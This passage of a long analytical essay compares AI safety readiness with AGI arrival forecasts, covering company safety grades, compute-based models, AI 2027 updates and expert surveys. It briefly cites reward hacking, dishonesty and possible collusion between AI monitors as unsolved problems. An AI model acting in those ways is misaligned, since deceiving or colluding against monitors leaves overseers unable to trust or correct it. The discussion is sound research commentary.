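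Anthropic's safety roadmap has a similar problem. An earlier version had an alignment goal due on October 1, 2026. On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal in its existing form, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective. It had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately flawed models less than it intended. Anthropic met another goal, on automated red-teaming (using AI to search for ways around its safeguards), before the January 2027 deadline. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. That goal was easier to judge because Anthropic had specified the comparison in advance.

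Anthropic also gives a readiness verdict in the roadmap. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the target date for its broadest security upgrade is July 2027.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the six categories, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a comparable catastrophe. An overall score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The results for the three top-scoring companies are below, with results from the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for comparison.

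| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | D |

The other six companies in the July edition all got an F for existential safety. If the requirement were a B in that category, no company would be close. Two editions with slightly different indicators are too few to project when a company would meet it.

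The grades measure company practice more than the state of research. Four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, and the reviewers counted this against them. A larger research field would not have prevented these reversals, and a headcount projection can't represent them. The reviewers also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". For them, even fully meeting Amodei's 2027 target would not be enough.

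According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's grades rest largely on public documents, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A secretive company with good practices would score badly.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, described another gap in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). More capable models have also been better aligned, he wrote, but alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what was wanted) and resistance to attack all remained unsolved. He was more encouraged that models could monitor other models, though this works only as long as they don't collude.

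Barak was most pessimistic about society, which he thought was not ready for AI and showed no sign of preparing. His examples included biological and cyber threats, economic disruption, laws to protect democracy, and international cooperation. If he is right, technical safety researchers could do all the work required of them and the world could still be unprepared. Non-technical staff in the field work on some of these problems, but governments make the decisions. Barak doubted that governments would use even a pause in AI development wisely, so extra years may help technical research more than they help institutions.

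### Do more people bring a solution closer?

All headcount requirements assume that twice as many people get roughly twice as much done. Some researchers reject this because they think alignment needs a new idea whose arrival nobody can schedule. P versus NP illustrates their view. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that mathematicians had spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on that problem in 55 years, much less than engineers spent on steam safety. It remained unsolved because few people could contribute and the existing methods didn't work, and hiring thousands more would not obviously have helped. If alignment is similar, much of the work so far was preliminary exploration, and "10% done" is meaningless.

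The essay replies that safety work in most fields is painstaking and cumulative. Engineers made aircraft and nuclear plants safer by adding precautions, studying failures and fixing weak points, and that work does go faster with more people. Barak also doubts that a single clever idea will solve alignment. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments and from methods that use more computing power to improve alignment.

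The reply is convincing for testing, monitoring and security, where the tasks are known. It is weaker for superhuman AI, and the essay concedes that some vital precaution might need a conceptual breakthrough, as steam safety needed thermodynamics. Even if effort matters, the number of people working on safety is an imperfect measure of it. One commenter on the essay noted that a few top researchers have a disproportionate influence on any field, so supporting them well could matter more than the total headcount.

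AI labor further complicates the measure. In 2026, AI systems solved one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. 80,000 Hours estimates that this took the equivalent of about a thousand years of human thinking. More computation may therefore solve some problems that adding people would not. This is less likely to work for alignment than for mathematics, because a proof can be checked, while a flawed alignment method might look sound until it failed.

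### Three requirements to test

A headcount requirement can support only rough conclusions, so it makes sense to test values that are far apart: 3, 10 and 100 times the 2025 technical workforce.

- **3 times, or 1,800 FTEs**, is at the upper end of the range for a steam-sized problem and just below the smallest of McAleese's recent projects.
- **10 times, or 6,000 FTEs**, corresponds to a field that is 10% done and growing steadily. It is somewhat more than McAleese's "few thousand".
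- **100 times, or 60,000 FTEs**, stands for a problem that approaches Apollo in size. It is a low figure for that purpose, since Apollo comes out at 130 times even with the essay's highest estimate of the safety work done so far.

The ratio to capabilities research and the results-based standards do not convert into any of these multiples. A field that reached 6,000 FTEs could still be shrinking relative to capabilities research, or have no reliable way to detect a deceptive model. Past growth is a usable guide only in the ten- to twentyfold range, so the data can't support any break-even date for the hundredfold requirement.

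## What dates do compute-anchored models and AI 2027 give?

For any given requirement, the verdict depends on the arrival date, and many of the earliest published dates come from models of computing power. These models treat AI progress as the result of spending on chips and research. Their inputs are firmer than intuition because people can count chips and dollars, but the modeler still has to guess how much would be enough, a problem that also arises in estimating how much safety work is needed.

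### From computing power to a date

A modeler first estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that reaches the milestone, then projects the largest training run a developer could carry out in each future year. The size of that run, called effective compute, is the developer's spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so it doubles if a new algorithm halves the computation needed for some result. The arrival date is when projected effective compute reaches the estimated requirement.

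If effective compute is now E₀, grows by a factor G every year and has to reach E∗, the arrival date is

T = t₀ + ln(E∗ / E₀) / ln(G)

This has the same form as the break-even formula for safety capacity, and the same weakness, since nobody knows E∗. The weakness matters less while growth is fast. In METR's February 2026 model, computing power starts out growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, a tenfold error in E∗ moves the arrival date by only 11 months.

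METR assumes that this growth in computing power slows after 2029 and is down to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at the early rate and more than ten years at the 2058 rate. If the milestone needs much more computing power than developers can reach by about 2030, reaching it could take a very long time, which is one reason these forecasts have long right tails.

The first people to forecast AI from computing power compared chips with the human brain in operations per second. According to AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

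Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain and projected how much algorithms would improve. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with a substantial chance of arrival in the 2030s or 2040s.

Cotra's dates depend on estimates of the brain's computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that these estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to them can move the dates by decades. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation would be enough for transformative AI, either. But the big revisions since 2020 came because developers scaled up training and improved algorithms faster than Cotra had assumed. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. Later reruns of the model with up-to-date trends give about 2030, not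 the 2050 that the same method gave originally.

### Letting AI speed up its own development

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop, in which AI helps with the research that improves AI. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research on algorithms and chips and makes effective compute grow faster still.

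Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with its original settings. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. In the model, only a few years might separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can replace human researchers. That would leave safety researchers less time between a clear warning and the deadline. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the result depends mostly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is very uncertain. They also note that nobody has systematically replicated either Davidson's model or Cotra's.

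Epoch AI's GATE model also includes the wider economy, where the effects of automation feed back into AI progress. With its median settings, it gives a date of 2034 for AGI.

METR's model is a simpler version of the same idea. Thomas Kwa built it to be easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, the AI 2027 team's forecasting model, and it has eight parameters instead of 33. The main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The model assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, and that the automated tasks never slow the research. At 50% automation, human researchers can therefore do twice as much work as they could alone, and at 99% a hundred times as much.

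Two equations describe the loop:

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln(E½)])

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how steeply automation rises along it. The second equation gives S′, the speed at which software improves. S′ rises with human labor (L), automation and computing power, while β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing power help.

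Kwa assumes that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Using the middle of that range and of his range for v, reaching 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that would take roughly 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full simulation also includes the slowdown in computing power, the difficulty of finding improvements and the help from automation, and gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation.

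Kwa chose cautious assumptions. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing what to research. The median date stays before 2036 unless going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. That increase would be quite high, but within the range Kwa considers possible. He concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

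This is a strong conclusion for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, and he can't test the model on the past because AI did too little research before 2025. The most useful result is probably that a much simpler model with cautious assumptions still gives a date in the early 2030s.

### One parameter, 21 years

Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Model concerns a single parameter that can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter affects how the model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

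From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

To turn this trend into a date, we have to decide what time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it reaches a month of working time in about September 2027, a working year in the fall of 2028, and 100 working years in the fall of 2030. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, those dates would be spring 2028, mid-2030 and spring 2034.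 An automated coder could arrive later than these dates, because the horizons assume a 50% success rate and a company would want a much higher one.

The parameter that Kwa criticizes sets whether each doubling is easier or harder than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches 100 working years in early 2029 and becomes infinite by late 2029. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, the horizon reaches 100 working years in early 2034. The AI Futures Project prefers the first kind of curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend must steepen at some point. That seems right, but neither this argument nor the data so far can establish how soon that will happen. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for the parameter to be estimated at all.

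### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. AI then improves itself so quickly that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, follows within about a year. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities would be slower.

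Kokotajlo and Lifland have both revised their timelines a good deal over the years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, defined as top-expert-dominating AI, though some of the older forecasts were for slightly different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
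| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came earlier. In 2018 his forecast implied a median of roughly 2070, and by November 2020 he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030. Lifland's median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, partly because AI did better on tests than he had expected. Anyone who judged readiness using Lifland's 2021 forecast would have assumed that safety researchers had almost four decades.

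Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 forecasters had pushed back their predictions by years. The forecasters objected that these articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI had moved back by two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

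The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. At that level, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In the last stage, AI improves itself with little human contribution.

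This model gave much later dates than the one behind AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. The older model assumed that software improvements never got harder to find, and it had a bug that overstated the speedup. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did including the computing power that experiments use. Changes to other estimates, mostly about time horizons, accounted for the rest.

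The forecasters say that improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did. This is partly reassuring, because they looked for mistakes and corrected them. But it also means that two versions of a model, made less than a year apart by largely the same people, could give dates that differ by more than the time safety capacity takes to double at 21% growth.

The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved this to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and good training data might run short. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085.

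Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI was just as spread out. His early-2026 distribution, which Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a 28% chance that it arrives by January 2029, 35% in the next presidential term and 13% in the one after. The cumulative chance is therefore 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, leaving 24% for later.

### Why they moved earlier again in 2026

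In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also came to think that an automated coder would need to complete tasks of one working year, rather than three, with 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project reports that the dates for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Its April charts put Kokotajlo's median for that milestone at about July 2029.

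Forecasters can update the doubling time using METR's measurements, but a change in the required time horizon reflects a judgment about what a company would need before it could do without its engineers. Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive.

The one they trust most uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing uplift minus 1 from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

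Small disagreements about present uplift matter less than one might think, but some estimates differ widely. Anthropic employees put their own uplift at about 4 in a survey from April 2026, and the same surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. With these numbers, the formula gives mid-2027. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 with Kokotajlo's doubling time gives spring 2030. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the survey estimates of uplift are probably too high, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated doubling time less than the estimated uplift.

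The other new method uses revenue. It assumes that a leading AI company's revenue rises exponentially with its models' capability, as measured by an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. In past data, each 15-point rise in the index went with a tenfold increase in revenue, and the index rose by about 15 points a year. The forecaster projects the index, converts it to revenue, and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. The authors expected revenue growth to slow, so they estimated the present rate at five- to sevenfold a year.

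The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue depends on more than capability, including profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. But companies can measure revenue fairly easily, while uplift is a more direct measure of automation that is much harder to observe.

All three methods gave similar dates when Kokotajlo chose the settings. He took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, since he had guessed the numbers before seeing the results. The reason is weak because he chose all the settings with the same general sense of how fast AI was moving, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own numbers for the full one.

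The three authors' resulting forecasts still differed a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they thought arrival was 90% likely were much further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. Halstead's settings gave nearly a 90% chance by January 2035, but he thought the model was overconfident and reduced this to 80%.

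### How closely has reality followed the scenario?

The authors also compared AI 2027's numbers with actual results on measures such as AI capabilities, revenue and the speedup of research. They found that progress was roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and reaches the automated coder 21 months later, at about the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress would take 28 months and end in August 2027. It would end in March 2027 at 90% and in October 2027 at 70%. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives early 2028.

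The calculation assumes that events keep following the scenario's path and only the speed differs. Some parts of the path have already turned out wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the authors' largest numerical error was on a survey question about how much the public cares about AI, which showed no change. Neither bears much on how quickly AI learns to code. It matters more that the authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, because on that measure reality started further behind the scenario than they had thought.

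### The November 2026 update

Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecasts again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, the update calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027, whereas the August comparison had found it behind. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

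All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Early in the year, Kokotajlo had put the chance at only 28% by January 2029.

They reached these dates in several ways. In one, they took the thousands of possible futures that the AI Futures Model generates and kept only those in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of the remaining futures, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. When they also required a speedup by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speedup grows more slowly in futures that meet both conditions than in most of those they had kept before.

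Simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates. Extending recent progress in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. None of the three accounts for further acceleration from automation, so the forecasters think these dates could be too late. But employees may overestimate their speedup.

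The update deserves weight because it responds to a measurement that was very unlikely under the previous model. But much of the change depends on one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's total acceleration. If the figure were 1.3, and some of that had other causes, the case for moving the forecasts so far would be much weaker. The update also keeps only a small fraction of the model's simulated futures, so it relies on a part of the model that nobody had expected to need. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

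Other well-informed people changed their forecasts less. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months before they did, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same thing about their internal progress. If he is right, some of the shift in November was a delayed reaction to older evidence.

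Lifland and colleagues also judge readiness, writing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They don't say how much safety work would be enough. But with arrival in 2027, even the projection that starts at 60% growth gives less than four times the 2025 safety capacity, so their verdict would hold for most proposed requirements.

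### The current dates side by side

The table gives the dates by which each forecast reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. A dash means the forecasters published no such figure, or published it only in a form that doesn't fit the column.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns of *Biological Anchors* | 2025 | Transformative AI | – | about 2030 | – |
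| GATE, median settings | 2025 | AGI | – | 2034 | – |
| METR, eight-parameter model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | – | 2032 | – |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Early 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
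| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| All authors, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | – | 2027 | – |
| All authors, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

The medians run from 2027 to 2034, a much smaller spread than the gap between AI 2027 and the original *Biological Anchors*. They still differ partly because the forecasts predict different milestones. The automated coder should arrive before top-expert-dominating AI, so Lifland's January 2030 and GATE's 2034 needn't conflict. The date of the forecast also matters. Kwa's model assumes that AI could do at most half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and nobody has published a rerun with METR's November estimate.

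In August, all three authors' 10% dates for an automated coder were close together, falling no later than the middle of 2027, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart. For a high requirement, the choice between Kokotajlo's distribution and Lifland's therefore mainly affects how likely it is that safety work gets decades more.

The AI Futures Project settled on its assumption of the fastest feasible progress only in August 2026. Its earlier dates are harder to interpret because its documentation implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed there would be none. In November the authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments did slow down, the milestones would come later than forecast, but the delay would not prove the forecasts wrong. Safety researchers would then have more time than any date in the table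 suggests.

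## What dates do expert surveys and forecasting platforms give?

Surveys and forecasting platforms combine many people's judgments, so their dates don't depend on one modeler's settings. Most of these dates are later than those from compute-anchored models, some by decades. They are also harder to check, because respondents can use any reasoning and don't have to explain it. But we can still examine who answered, how the organizers worded the question, and how they combined the answers into a single curve.

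### Four rounds of one survey

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round had all published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. Grace and colleagues kept the survey short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor.

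Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

This method mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but the typical researcher may not have given it 10%. The average would be the same if a fifth of them had said 50% and the rest had said 0%.

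The fitted curves also matter more for distant dates. The median for full automation of labor, 2116, was 93 years away, while the last fixed date was usually 50 years away. Anyone who thought the milestone less than 50% likely by then never gave a median, so their median is inferred from the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and averaging require several judgment calls.

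The form of the question also has a large effect on the forecast. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it at about 2057, 34 years away. The published median of 2047 weights the two forms equally because Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. At 21% annual growth, safety capacity would double almost five times in the 17 years between those answers, so a readiness verdict could depend on how the survey question was worded.

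The medians from the four rounds are below. The 2016 figures for respondents and full automation come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey year | Respondents | HLMI, median | Full automation of labor, median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
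| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so an update is understandable. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

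Answers about specific tasks changed little, which is harder to explain. Both rounds asked about 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. If researchers had concluded from particular capabilities that AI was ahead of schedule, we would expect the task dates to have moved more. They may instead have changed their general impression of the field, which is a weaker reason to move a deadline by 13 years.

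Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for a 10% chance of full automation moved only from 2036 to 2037. A planner concerned mainly with early arrival would have learned almost nothing from the changes in the medians over those years.

AI Impacts ran its 2024 survey in December of that year but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues it sampled from. These researchers see new models before anyone else, and many of them expect AGI soon, so having too few of them in the sample probably makes the median forecast later.

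The answers are two years old. When the respondents gave them, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time took a skilled person less than about an hour, compared with up to 27 hours in November 2026. The median HLMI date became five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If it kept moving at that pace for two more years, it would now be about 2032, close to the compute-anchored models, but this is a guess because nobody has run a newer round.

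### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It surveys the same people every month for three years. The panel has a much wider range of expertise than AI Impacts' sample. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. LEAP also surveys superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

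The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

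The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to account for this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions, but by the panel's own numbers, a verdict that treats 2050 as a plain median sets the deadline about seven years too early.

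LEAP's date is also later than the 2024 survey's median for HLMI, although HLMI seems harder because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Differences in the mix of experts may explain part of the gap. Unlike HLMI, the LEAP question also requires that a company sell the system and that most panelists agree it qualifies, which could take them a while. An AI that a company used only internally wouldn't count, even if it were dangerous.

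Asking panelists to predict their panel's view has already caused confusion. In its first wave, LEAP asked panelists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a world close to the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that panelists had been predicting the panel's view rather than estimating the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

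LEAP panelists' forecasts have risen only slowly. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Progress was already outpacing one of the eighth wave's forecasts while the survey was open. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. In May 2026, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for tasks completed with 50% reliability is 3.6 months. If the 80% figure doubled at the same rate, it would pass eight hours by about October 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the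 older pace, it would do so in early 2027.

The next wave, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

### How Metaculus decides that AGI has arrived

Forecasting platforms need questions that someone can eventually settle, so the best-known Metaculus question on AGI, open since August 2020, defines AGI by a set of tests that one unified AI system must be able to pass. The system has to get through a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which human judges try to expose it as a machine. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it also needs expertise in many fields, strong results on difficult intelligence tests, and enough skill with a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

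These criteria make the question much less vague, but the arrival date depends on whichever test AI passes last. An AI could automate most AI research and still fail to assemble a model car. The Metaculus date could therefore be too late for someone worried about dangerous research AI. It could also be too early, because an AI might pass every test and still be unable to run a research program.

When the question opened, forecasters put AGI about 50 years away, in roughly 2070. The median date later fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 within twelve months. It continued to fall after that, but has moved later since early 2025.

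| Date of forecast | 25% | Median | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| September 2026 | – | February 2033 | – |

The 2025 figures come from saved copies of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The August copy lists 1,741 forecasters. Longterm Wiki saved the March 2026 version of the page, and a reader quoted the September median in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

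The median date was about five years away in February 2025 and more than six years away in September 2026, while time horizons grew quickly. The robotics test may be making the forecast date later, or the crowd may have been too optimistic in early 2025. The September figure also came two months before METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

On Manifold, a market where people bet play money, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses criteria copied from Metaculus. Its expected date in April 2026 was 2036. The difference from Metaculus is probably smaller than it looks, because Manifold displays an average, and a few bets on very distant dates pull an average later but hardly affect a median.

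Another Manifold question defines AGI more loosely, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this definition more subjective but closer to what people mean by AGI. The definition leaves out the model car requirement, so it is arguably more relevant to safety research, but people could disagree for years about whether AGI had been reached.

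### Individual experts and what they are predicting

Ord's forecast for transformative AI is among the most cautious from a well-known individual, mainly because it covers such a wide range of dates. He made it early in 2026, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. In Forethought, he also gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

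Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident in a narrow range. Many experts' own forecasts are also broad, and he found that several leading estimates of AI timelines from 2023 each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. The argument is strong against anyone who is sure of 2027 or 2045. It is less helpful for deciding exactly how wide a range should be, because new evidence could make some of those earlier disagreements irrelevant.

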